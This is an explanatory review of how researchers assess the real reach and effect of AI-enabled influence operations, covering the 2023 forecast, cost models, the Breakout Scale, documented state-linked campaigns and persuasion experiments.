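# How disinformation researchers judge the real impact of AI-enabled influence operations

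## What did researchers expect AI to change about influence operations?

An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to sway what a target audience thinks, says or does. Governments run them against foreign publics and their own citizens, and politicians and hired marketing firms run them too. The message can be true, but concealment distinguishes an operation from ordinary campaigning. For example, employees of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company in St Petersburg, posed as angry Black American activists on Twitter. An AI-enabled influence operation uses generative AI for some of this work, such as writing posts, inventing personas or translating. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) was a detailed early attempt to predict what that would change.

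Every influence operation has to produce content and get it to people, whether through inauthentic accounts (social media accounts that hide or misstate who runs them), a fake news site, or a real editor who does not know where an article came from. The people who see it then have to believe it or pass it on. An operation that aims only to distract does not need to be believed, since it succeeds if the audience spends its attention elsewhere. A language model helps most obviously with producing content, so much of its impact depends on whether propagandists were ever limited by how much they could produce.

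### Reach, engagement and effect

Reach is the number of people who saw a piece of content. Engagement is their visible reaction to it, such as likes, comments and shares. Researchers typically use engagement, which Goldstein and colleagues call an inadequate proxy for influence. An effect is a change in what people believe or do, compared with what they would have believed or done without the operation.

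Langlois-Berthelot and Janin (2026) point out in *Maps Without Destinations?* that a person can see a message without taking it in, take it in without believing it, and believe it without acting on it. They would count only changed behaviour as influence. Goldstein and colleagues also count hardened beliefs, attention drawn away from an awkward story, and a general loss of trust in honest sources. This wider definition is closer to what propagandists want, but it is much harder to measure.

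It is usually hard to tell what would have happened without an influence operation, but occasionally it is easy. In 2016 IRA staff used false identities on Facebook to organise protests and counter-protests outside an Islamic centre in Houston, which would not have happened without them. Andrés Sepúlveda, a Colombian operative who went to prison, claimed to have worked on presidential elections in nine countries, and judged success partly by how fast planted rumours spread. Wanless (2020), in *On Disinformation*, objects that this is weak evidence of an effect on votes, which depend on many other things. To show an effect, an analyst needs a baseline, a reason to connect the operation to a particular change, and a way to track that change in the audience. Bateman, Hickok and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations*, reviewed the research and found measurable effects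 on both beliefs and behaviour, though the studies did not answer the most pressing policy questions.

To measure AI's part in any effect, researchers also need to compare the operation with the same one run by people alone. If a firm would have written much the same posts by hand and reached the same readers, AI saved it some wages but changed nothing for the audience. If the operation could not have existed without AI, researchers can attribute its whole effect to AI. Most of the 2023 predictions are about what propagandists can afford to do, so researchers still have to make both comparisons.

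### A forecast from before ChatGPT

The project began with a two-day workshop in October 2021, where 30 experts on disinformation and machine learning discussed the threat and possible responses. The report followed in January 2023, and its six authors said it did not represent a consensus of the participants. They were Josh Goldstein, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET); Girish Sastry and Matthew Gentzel of OpenAI; and Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory. OpenAI sold access to the kind of model under discussion, and the authors flagged the possible bias.

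Most operators did not yet have access to a good language model. When the workshop met, OpenAI still had a waiting list for GPT-3, its leading model. According to the report's 2022 survey of the field, no free online tool could write state-of-the-art text at scale; OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. According to *Researchers*, a CyberScoop news story on the report's release, there was still no evidence that anyone had used language models in an influence operation.

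Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues called their task "inherently speculative" and said that their projections for the technology were "not intended as explicit forecasts". They considered only text, not images or video. But they were highly confident that propagandists would find language models useful. Their short web summary, *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, went further and said that the models would "likely transform online influence operations". A tool can be useful to a propagandist without influencing the audience at all, a point Goldstein made to CyberScoop when he warned against "threat inflation".

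### The argument from cost

Most of the predictions start from the cost of producing text. Suppose an operator pays a writer $4 an hour to produce ten posts an hour, so each post costs 40 cents. If a model writes the drafts and the same person reviews 50 an hour, each draft costs 8 cents to check. A usable post then costs 16 cents if half the drafts are usable. If only one in five is usable, it costs 40 cents, the same as before.

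Let *w* be the hourly wage, *h* the number of posts a person writes in an hour, *r* the number of drafts a person reviews in an hour, *p* the share of drafts good enough to use, and *c* the cost of generating one draft. A post costs *w*/*h* to write by hand and (*w*/*r* + *c*)/*p* to produce with a model. Since *c* is tiny compared with wages, the model is cheaper roughly whenever *r*/*h* is greater than 1/*p*, which is not a demanding condition.

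One of the co-authors, Musser (2023), later estimated the savings in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. Using pay and quotas from press reports on Russian troll farms ($1.41 to $9.53 an hour for 5 to 25 posts), he calculated that a human-written post costs 44 cents on average, while generating one costs less than 3 cents. If reviewing is two to ten times as fast as writing, a model saves money on average once about 25% of its drafts are usable. If 75% are usable, an operator saves more than $3 million over ten million tweets, about two thirds of the cost of having people write them.

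Those savings apply only to writing. Musser acknowledges that maintaining a large network of inauthentic accounts often costs more than producing the text it posts. Musser also estimates, from data that Twitter released, that actors linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted some 17 million inauthentic tweets before December 2021. Some of those tweets were automated filler, but operators on that scale were hardly short of text, so cheaper writing should help most in operations that had too few writers.

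### Actors, behaviour and content

Goldstein and colleagues sorted their predictions using the ABC framework, which describes an operation by its actors, their deceptive behaviour and their content. François (2019) proposed the framework in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* because each of the three calls for different remedies. Security specialists look for actors, consumer protection law may suit deceptive behaviour, and rules about content quickly raise free speech concerns. An operation can also be fake in one of these respects and genuine in another. In March 2019, Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines because the people behind them had coordinated through fake accounts, not because of what they posted. Alexandre Alaphilippe, who directs the research group EU DisinfoLab, argues in Brookings' *Adding a ‘D’ to the ABC disinformation framework* that the framework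 also needs a D for distribution.

Goldstein and colleagues expected AI to bring more propagandists, and more varied ones, because people who had found influence operations too expensive could now afford to start. They gave two examples of what one person could do. A researcher trained a freely available model on posts from the message board 4chan, then used it to publish more than 30,000 posts there. A Harvard medical student sent machine-written comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and volunteers later could not tell them from comments by people. These cases show that a lone amateur had the means, but not that many people wanted to do this or that the text changed anyone's mind.

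They also expected firms that sell propaganda for hire to become more important. Such firms would gain an edge by automating their writing. Companies that offer access to language models would also struggle to justify turning away a marketing agency, because it has honest uses for them.

The authors made three predictions about behaviour. Campaigns would grow, since producing text would no longer limit their size. Existing methods would get cheaper, such as testing a message on one platform before spreading it to others. New methods would also appear, above all chatbots that argue with one target at a time and articles rewritten for each type of reader. The evidence for this last prediction was suggestive at best. In one experiment, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails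 at the same rate or only slightly less often, depending on the topic, which shows that a model can pass for a constituent. The authors said they did not know whether tailored text persuades people better than one good article for everybody, and by enough to justify the effort.

For content, researchers predicted that AI would make messages more credible and persuasive, and propaganda harder to discover. Foreign operators give themselves away through misused idioms, repeated grammatical errors, and even a backtick where a native speaker would type an apostrophe. They also copy and paste, and investigators look for identical wording across many accounts. A language model writes fluently and words each message differently. In one experiment, propaganda articles by GPT-3 were nearly as persuasive as articles from real covert campaigns. That is a striking result for a 2020 model, but the comparison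 was with existing propaganda, which may not persuade many people.

Researchers had the clearest reason to expect a change in long articles. Operators use these for narrative laundering, in which they plant an invented story and pass it through intermediaries until real people repeat it without knowing its origin. Russian military intelligence ran a site called the Inside Syria Media Center, whose invented reporters placed articles with publications that believed the reporters were real. The scheme failed when the reporters began to plagiarise one another and an editor noticed. IRA-linked operators then hired real freelance journalists to write for their front outlets, but the freelancers grew curious about their employer. With a model that writes a new article in seconds, operators no longer need to plagiarise or hire journalists who might ask questions.

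### Four stages for intervention

A propagandist who wants to use a language model needs an existing model, access to it, a way to spread what it writes, and an audience that will take it in. Goldstein and colleagues therefore looked for countermeasures at four stages: model construction, model access, content dissemination and belief formation.

Developers could mix subtly altered "radioactive" examples into a model's training data, so that the model's output carries a statistical trace. Researchers at Meta had made this work for images with as little as 1% of the data altered, but a tweet has far less room for a hidden signal. Governments could also restrict the supply of AI chips, as the United States did to China in October 2022.

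At the access stage, model providers could cap each customer's output or review unusually heavy users. But each provider has a commercial reason to be laxer than its rivals, and none can monitor an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. Musser estimates that if an open-weight model performs 90% as well as the best monitored one, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-tweet campaign.

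To limit dissemination, the authors suggested that platforms send suspicious posts to model providers, who would compare them with stored outputs. A match could help identify other accounts run by the same user. Platforms could also require proof that a human is posting, for example through live video. This would hinder bots that post directly from a model, but it would do little to stop an employee who pastes in the text by hand.

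Measures at the belief stage focus on the audience, through media literacy lessons or AI tools that help readers check a claim. The authors worried about side effects. People who learn that any account may be a bot can use that idea to dismiss anyone who disagrees with them.

They judged each measure by whether it is technically possible, whether the people who would have to act have the incentive and the legal power to do so, what harm it might cause, and how much it would reduce the threat. Removing all AI-written text from the internet, for example, would do the most to reduce the threat, but it is not technically possible, and the people who would have to do it lack the incentive or the legal power. No measure did well on all four criteria, and they declined to endorse any. Which stage deserves the most effort has since become a separate dispute.

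### What they left open

The authors listed several unknowns that could affect how AI changed influence operations. Ordinary research might produce new persuasive abilities as a by-product. Propagandists might build specialised models instead of using general ones, though Musser calculated that even a state running many large operations a year would probably not save money by training its own. Governments or industries might agree that using AI for influence operations was unacceptable. The authors also did not know whether states would invest heavily, or when easy-to-use tools would reach the public. Public access mattered because AI-generated profile pictures had become common in influence operations once anyone could get one from a website. ChatGPT gave the public an easy-to-use tool almost at once.

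Outsiders can check several of the predictions when a platform or model provider removes an operation and publishes the details. Readers can often learn who ran the operation, whether a hired firm took part, how much it posted, whether its accounts repeated each other's wording and whether any of them held conversations with targets. Graphika, the network-analysis firm where François worked, later judged the predictions against actual operations. A rise in AI-enabled operations does not necessarily mean there are more propagandists, because existing operators may have switched tools. To test the prediction about newcomers, researchers need a count of operators from before the models arrived.

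Researchers can test persuasiveness with experiments, which can show how a text affects people who have agreed to read it, but not whether they would have come across it otherwise. The prediction that propaganda would become harder to discover is the most difficult to test. If it is right, the best examples will be missing from every list of known operations, and researchers will have to rely on indirect signs, such as an operation that ran for years before anyone noticed, or one that a model provider found in its own logs after the platforms had missed it.

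## How much attention have AI-enabled operations attracted?

Investigators who expose an influence operation can rarely question the people who saw it, but they can usually see where its posts went, so they mostly measure attention. They count views, likes and followers, and look for breakout, the spread of an operation's content beyond its own accounts to real users, other platforms or the press.

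### The Breakout Scale

*The Breakout Scale*, published by Ben Nimmo in 2020, sets out a common measure that divides influence operations into six categories. Nimmo wanted a measure that any researcher could repeat, using evidence that is visible as soon as an operation posts. The analyst checks how many platforms and communities the content has reached, and whether journalists, celebrities or governments have reacted to it.

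| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Out of social media and into the mainstream press |
| Five | To celebrities, political candidates or other high-profile people, who amplify it |
| Six | To a policy response or other concrete action; a call for violence also qualifies |

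Nimmo's scale has no minimum audience. An article in one regional newspaper can reach Category Four, while a video that millions of people watch only on YouTube stays in Category Two. Nimmo gives journalists and politicians this much weight because they carry a story to people who would never have come across the accounts that started it. The scale suits operations meant to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes another framework for operations that don't need a large audience because they work through individual conversations or by joining a community.

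A rating from June 2026 is an example of this method. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign that the company named "Tech and Tariffs". Its operators, probably in China, used ChatGPT to write short comments and draw cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. They told ChatGPT to show President Trump in the cartoons but leave out Xi Jinping. Inauthentic accounts on X posted the comments and cartoons, and linked accounts falsely complained that their ChatGPT data had leaked.

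OpenAI found the campaign only on X, so it could have reached Category Two only by spreading through several communities there. Most of the posts had little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI saw no evidence of breakout. No authentic account with a large following had repeated the story about leaked data either, so the campaign belonged in Category One. OpenAI was investigating an attack on itself, which gave it more reason to exaggerate the campaign than to play it down. Still, the rating is a minimum, since it covers only the posts that OpenAI found. One article in a mainstream newspaper would have raised the campaign to Category Four.

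OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes two operations that reached news sites despite having hardly any followers. The first, "Trolling Stone", defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but regional news sites in Argentina appear to have published some of its articles. The second, "No Bell", was probably run from Russia and placed articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly has a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with Godsin's byline and no credible evidence that he exists. The Inside Syria Media Center had used the same method earlier, but No Bell used an AI model to write the articles.

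OpenAI put both operations at the low end of Category Four. The rating shows that editors accepted the articles, but not whether anyone read them, because OpenAI had no readership figures.

### Graphika's nine cases

Graphika tried to judge AI-enabled operations as a group in *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), which uses the ABC framework to sort nine operations equally under actors, behaviour and content. The actors group contains Spamouflage, a Chinese network that Graphika has followed since 2019, and two Russian operations that imitate news outlets, Doppelgänger and CopyCop. The behaviour group contains Falsos Amigos, Shadow Play and Sneer Review, which used AI to publish in bulk. The content group contains the pro-Russian operations Overload and Undercut, and some YouTube channels on which imitations of Oprah Winfrey and other celebrities praise India.

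Sadek and Fulde-Hardy call this a representative sample of documented operations. It can represent only detected operations, and clumsy ones are easier to detect. For example, CopyCop left AI prompts in its published articles. Falsos Amigos passed off articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN as its own, but some of its thumbnails still carried the CGTN logo.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy conclude that AI has made operations faster and larger without making them good. Graphika mostly found poor grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and template websites, rather than the fluent, convincing propaganda that the 2023 forecast had led people to expect. Engagement figures suggested that few real people responded. CopyCop set up more than 200 websites in 2025, and Falsos Amigos ran 11 sites and 16 social media accounts in several languages. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy do not compare these totals with what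 the same operators managed before they had AI, so the claim about speed and scale rests largely on investigators' experience.

The evidence on reach is also uneven. For several cases, the researchers report that the content gained no traction, but give no figures. They describe engagement with CopyCop's posts as minimal, but also cite VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, which found that the operation had achieved very high visibility. Both could be right if a few stories spread widely while most of the websites had no readers.

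Shadow Play is the hardest case to interpret. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which exposed it in 2023, counted at least 30 YouTube channels and more than 4,500 video essays, in which AI voices argued that China was superior to the United States. The channels had 730,000 subscribers and 120 million views, or roughly 27,000 per video. Yet some videos had no comments, and inauthentic accounts had probably written the comments on the rest. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy conclude that the videos failed to win organic engagement.

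That is a fair reading of the comments, but it does not show who was watching. Somebody may have bought the views, or real people may have watched without commenting. YouTube's public counters look the same in either case. Fake engagement is sold openly, and Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, ran an experiment on how well platforms detect and counter it.

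### Operation Overload on TikTok

Operators sometimes fake engagement so badly that it is obvious. Operation Overload uses stolen media logos and AI voices to pass its videos off as the work of Euronews, the BBC and others. It began posting on TikTok in late May 2025, and by the end of June the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that tracks extremism and disinformation, had found more than 60 of its accounts there. One of them, posing as a Euronews journalist, had nearly 300,000 views.

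ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) gives good reasons to distrust figures like that. Some of the operation's TikTok accounts had more likes than views, and on one post the ratio was nearly ten to one, which is hard to explain if the viewers were human. On X, one bot network made all its reposts of a given post within the same minute. The Bluesky figures are the most reliable, because ISD detected no bots there. The average Bluesky post got less than one like.

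The platforms were also deleting the material quickly. X removed 73% of the posts in ISD's sample, up from 20% in the previous quarter, and TikTok and Bluesky each removed more than 90%. A video may therefore have had low engagement because people ignored it or because moderators removed it before many people saw it. ISD thinks both happened, since it also found no substantial organic engagement with the posts that stayed up.

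Overload's operators also write directly to fact-checkers and researchers, probably to waste their time or win publicity. A researcher who responds with an alarmed report may give the operation more attention than its own accounts did. ISD now recommends writing about Overload only if it attracts real users or changes tactics, or if researchers find patterns in large datasets that would help detect it.

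### Effort and impact

Renée DiResta, a co-author of the 2023 forecast, holds that evidence of effort in operations like these is not evidence of impact. She repeated the point in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) in September, after X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. The number of accounts, posts or websites measures the operators' effort, and a network of that size can still post for months without reaching anyone.

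DiResta illustrates the rule with six networks that Twitter removed in 2022, three of which it linked to China and three to Iran. The networks had commented on that year's US midterm elections while posing as Americans. DiResta, Cryst and colleagues (2022) analysed the tweets for the Stanford Internet Observatory and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) in *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*. Of the 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) had no likes.

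This research came out on 1 November 2022, weeks before ChatGPT. Most propaganda tweets already failed to attract attention when people had to write them, so when an AI-enabled network gets no likes today, its use of AI is not the obvious explanation. Large amounts of easily produced text also add to a supply that audiences were already ignoring.

The 84% figure probably overstates the failure somewhat. The total includes retweets, and one account made more than 300 a day. Twitter credits likes on a retweet to the original tweet, so the retweets themselves could hardly have received any.

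The total also hides some successes. One network of just 16 accounts, mostly posing as left-wing Americans, produced 3.5% of the tweets and received 1.36 million likes, about 55 per tweet. Its most successful account, @AliciaSmith987, had 24,319 followers, and several dozen of its tweets received more than 5,000 engagements each. The operators had joined a community of anti-Trump users who promised to follow one another back, which gave them an audience eager to share.

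Another account, 10Votes81, posed as a progressive advocacy group. It had only 2,244 followers, but a Texas candidate for county commissioner shared its endorsement, the Senate candidate John Fetterman thanked it for its support, and an NBC station in Washington quoted one of its tweets. This attention is at least Category Four by Nimmo's criteria, but an analyst who looked only at the average tweet would have missed it.

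DiResta and colleagues still judged that the networks had not attracted significant engagement overall, and gave Twitter's staff some of the credit for stopping them early.

### One prompt, six audiences

In February 2026 OpenAI reported a case close to a natural experiment. "Fish Food" was a content farm linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI later found six of them on X, each on a different account. Their view counts ranged from 57 to more than 150,000.

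One model wrote all the tweets from the same prompt, so AI authorship cannot explain the difference in views. OpenAI attributes it to the accounts that posted the tweets. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed from an account with 827. This explanation is convincing but may be incomplete, because the larger account had about 725 times as many followers, while its tweet got more than 2,600 times as many views.

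Six tweets are a tiny sample, and there were no human-written tweets from the same accounts to compare them with. The case shows that AI text does not automatically attract an audience, but not whether a human writer would have done better or worse. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells AI-generated text, although X displays view counts publicly, so outsiders can check the main figures for any tweets still online. OpenAI placed Fish Food at the top end of Category Three because its content had spread widely on X and Telegram but not into the mainstream press.

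A model provider also cannot see what operators do without its model. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. Later that month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead with other tools.

OpenAI then searched for the campaign online and found YouTube videos with no more than four views and a meme with 108. These counts cover only what was left after platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, according to the user's own report, so they don't show that the campaign failed completely. OpenAI learned of the campaign only because the user sought help with its paperwork.

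### AI videos that people did watch

DFRLab has examined AI content several times but has not reached a general conclusion about its reach. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* deals mainly with fake profile pictures and does not measure engagement. It concludes that few cases have attracted wide attention and that it is not yet clear how users respond to AI-generated images.

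DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) reports larger numbers. At least 24 TikTok accounts connected with Doppelgänger and Undercut posted hundreds of videos, often with AI narration, and received millions of views. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, by contrast, saw no traction for Undercut's posts about Moldova's election in September 2025. How analysts judge an operation can depend heavily on which of its posts they collect.

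The largest figure by far is in DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), which found that 26 channels in English and Russian had more than 1.8 billion views and nearly two million subscribers in total. The channels use AI scripts and voices, and in some cases synthetic newsreaders, to mix real news with invented events. One video falsely announced that a Russian attack had destroyed the port of Mykolaiv.

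A single channel accounts for more than a billion of those views. Several channels are older than the AI content, including one from 2007, and DFRLab suspects that someone turned them into content farms in 2025. The lifetime totals may therefore include views of older, quite different videos.

DFRLab does not link the channels to any government. It describes their videos as designed to farm views, and it saw advertisements running on them. If the owners only want advertising money, this is not an influence operation, even if some viewers now believe that the port is gone. The channels' reach still shows that AI-made political video can find a mass audience.

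Other researchers have found the same thing. GADMO (2026), a German and Austrian fact-checking network, published the news agency AFP's analysis of dozens of AI images and videos that appear to show Ukrainian soldiers weeping or laying down their arms near the city of Pokrovsk. The clips often had millions of views on TikTok and YouTube.

Graphika has since reported on AI-enabled accounts with more engaged audiences than those in *Cheap Tricks*. In *Pundit by Prompt*, Sadek and Turner (2026) identified over 300 accounts and channels on which AI personas, or deepfakes of real commentators, discuss world affairs. Much of the commentary was factual, with a recurring anti-Western and pro-Chinese slant. Users subscribed, commented and asked the personas questions, even though most of the YouTube videos were labelled as AI-generated, altered or dubbed. Sadek and Turner could not identify the operators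 or confirm that they worked together, and they suspect that some were motivated by money.

The biggest audiences belong mostly to channels whose owners are unknown and whose purpose may be commercial. Many of the operations that investigators have traced to states or their contractors attract little attention. Incentives may explain part of this difference. The instructions for Trolling Stone required 20 posts a day from each fake account, along with daily progress reports. Staff can meet that quota even if nobody reads their posts, so they have less reason to build an audience than a channel that depends on advertising.

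### The 2026 midterms

It was also unclear who ran the AI avatar accounts that posted during the US midterm campaign. According to Media Confidential (2026), which summarised reporting by The New York Times in April, the newspaper had found at least 304 TikTok accounts since January that used AI avatars to post political content. Researchers at Purdue University found another dozen on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, and the security firm Alethea found nine on YouTube. Several accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts passed 500,000 views. None carried an AI label. The accounts seemed aimed at conservatives, but experts could not say whether a hired content farm, a foreign government or someone running a private experiment was behind them.

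Researchers suspected China was behind Spamouflage, but they had much less evidence of an audience. ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026), an Associated Press story from 30 October, reports that the network was again questioning the integrity of American elections. Darren Linvill, who tracks it at Clemson University, saw "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation", though he thought it more effective at harassing Chinese people abroad. The story gives no engagement figures to test his judgement against.

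Graphika flagged one account with more than 200,000 followers that was posting pro-Chinese and divisive American content. The account still presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture, and many of its followers had presumably signed up for posts on that subject. Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked the account or the original owner had sold it.

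## Does low engagement mean low impact?

Engagement figures don't capture people who come to agree with a post without liking, sharing or commenting on it, or people who hear the story from a friend and never see the post. Researchers can study the first group by giving people the text and asking what they think.

### Persuasion when people have to read the text

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, describe the GPT-3 experiment that the 2023 forecast cited. They took six short articles from covert campaigns, probably Russian or Iranian, and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with the main claims, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Each person read articles on two topics and answered questions about the other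 four without reading about them.

| What respondents read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles that made the intended point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Best GPT-3 article on each topic, from better-written prompts | 52.7% |

Two of the 18 unselected GPT-3 articles missed the intended point. Without them, the gap between the model and the human propagandists was no longer statistically significant. The 52.7% figure overstates how persuasive GPT-3 was, because the researchers picked the best article on each topic by its survey results, which selects for luck as well as good writing. Many respondents had also probably never considered whether sanctions had left Syria short of medical supplies, so one article could change their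 views a lot. Goldstein and colleagues suggest testing topics that people know more about.

GPT-3 is obsolete, and later experiments use conversational chatbots. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training models specifically to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing their prompts increased it by up to 27%. Personalising the arguments had a smaller effect. The 2023 forecast had left open whether tailoring text was worth the effort, and this result suggests that propagandists would gain more from improving their prompts. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, but that would not deter a propagandist.

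*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports two survey experiments in which seven leading AI models shifted political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. Current models can persuade people who engage with them.

A propagandist first has to reach people who will read the article attentively. Goldstein and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or finished the survey in under three minutes, but a crowded feed is full of people who pay that little attention. Suppose a GPT-3 article appears in the feeds of 100,000 people and one in a hundred reads it. If those 1,000 readers respond as the survey participants did, about 190 more of them will agree with its claim than if they hadn't read it, or about 0.2% of everyone who could have seen it. The number will be lower if most of the people who click already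 agreed, or if the next post in the feed contradicts the article.

The impact could also be higher, because real campaigns repeat their claims and people are more inclined to believe a claim they have seen before (the illusory truth effect). *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes how operators already exploit this effect by posting the same message repeatedly, a tactic that AI could improve by rewording each copy.

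Field studies avoid forced attention by following people who came across propaganda in their own feeds. *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) cites two such studies of the IRA's Twitter accounts, one covering the 2016 election and the other late 2017. Neither found any change in political attitudes or behaviour. Both concern a Russian operation that predates generative AI, so they cannot show what AI adds.

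### One propaganda site before and after AI

A Russian operation published fabricated stories on DC Weekly, a fake Washington news site with invented journalists. Until September 2023, its operators filled the rest of the site by copying articles from outlets such as RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and replacing the outlet's name with their own. On 20 September they began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles instead, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The date is fairly certain, because the word-for-word copying stopped and one article that day carried a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

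Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed the 22,889 articles that the site published from April to November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Because output had slumped in the two months before the switch, they compared it with the busier period before the slump to avoid exaggerating the increase. Instructions that leaked into the articles show that the operators also used the model to score possible source articles for importance and to give the rewritten ones a cynical tone about NATO and the American government.

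Wack and colleagues also conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics. They used a statistical model that treats each article as a mixture of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of each mixture:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

*pᵢ* is the share of the article that belongs to topic *i*. Entropy is zero if an article has a single topic and rises as the mixture becomes more even. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But entropy measures the mix of topics within each article, so a site could score highly by running the same mixed article every day. The change of sources is better evidence, since the operators had previously relied on a few fiercely partisan sites that covered a narrow range of subjects.

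The last part of the study was a survey experiment with 880 Americans, using 20 of the site's articles on Ukraine, half from before the site switched to GPT-3. Both sets persuaded readers, and Wack and colleagues found no significant difference between them in persuasiveness or in how credible readers thought the site was. The earlier articles were copies of work by human writers at established outlets, so this is a respectable result for GPT-3, but it does not show that AI made the propaganda more convincing.

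The case supports the 2023 argument from cost, because the operators published much more with no measurable loss of quality. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else may have changed at the site that September. They also measured the site's output, not its readership, and most of the rewritten news was there to make the site look like a working newspaper. The occasional invented stories were the ones that spread. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one claiming that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts.

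### Eleven invented stories about Zelenskyy

The operation behind DC Weekly, which Microsoft later named Storm-1516, is still running. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes a campaign from this September and notes that the operation has been publicly linked to Russian military intelligence.

Storm-1516 specialises in narrative laundering. Researchers name the steps after the stages of money laundering: placement of the invented story, layering through sources that look more and more legitimate, and integration, when real people repeat it. VIGINUM studied 77 of the operation's stories and found that paid influencers did most of the layering, with no widespread use of bots. Warren and colleagues cite a CNN report in which a pro-Trump influencer said a Russian agent had paid him $100 to post a fake video about voter fraud.

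Warren and colleagues wanted to know how much such stories change what people talk about. They chose 11 stories, released between July 2023 and December 2024, which claimed that Zelenskyy or his wife, Olena Zelenska, had made extravagant purchases, including a Bugatti, Cartier jewellery and a French vineyard. These details make the stories easy to trace, because almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, and it is hard to discuss the jewellery story without the word "Cartier".

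For each story the researchers wrote a keyword search. They used a commercial monitoring service to count the posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy or Zelenska, and then the posts that also contained the story's keywords. Dividing the second count by the first gave the story's share of the conversation. They did this for the four weeks before a story's release, the week of release and the four weeks after, which made nine weeks for each of 11 stories, or 99 observations. They then fitted this equation:

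*yᵢₜ* = *aᵢ* + *B₀*Week0 + *B₁*Week1 + … + *B₄*Week4 + *eᵢₜ*

Here *yᵢₜ* is the share for story *i* in week *t*, *aᵢ* is that story's average share before its release, and *eᵢₜ* is the part the equation doesn't explain. Each *B* is the average rise across all the stories in a given week, starting with the week of release. The researchers repeated the analysis with Google searches. They also had an AI model label 40,000 posts about Zelenskyy, to see whether talk of corruption in general had increased.

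| Measure | Before release | Release week | One week later | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on X with the story's keywords | under 0.1% | +7.6 points | +0.9 points | no clear change |
| Posts on X implying corruption | 10.2% | +6.8 points | no clear change | no clear change |
| Google searches with the story's keywords | 0.1% | +5.3 points | +2.5 points | +0.8 points |

Linvill rounds the first result, 7.6%, to 8% in an interview published by Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, and says any marketing company would celebrate it. People posted about Zelenskyy an average of roughly 75,000 times a day, so 7.6% of a typical week's posts would be about 40,000. That is a substantial response to an invented story, though it faded quickly. Over the full 18 months, the 11 stories raised the share of posts implying corruption by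 only about one percentage point, from roughly 10% to 11%.

The rise in keywords is very unlikely to be a coincidence, since people had no other reason to start discussing Zelenskyy and Bugattis in the same week. The corruption result is less certain because real news about Ukrainian corruption could have broken in some of those weeks, and the AI labels were rough. In a check of 299 posts, the model found only 58% of those that human coders had marked as implying corruption. The result still matters because it suggests that the stories added to the accusations against Zelenskyy rather than just replacing others.

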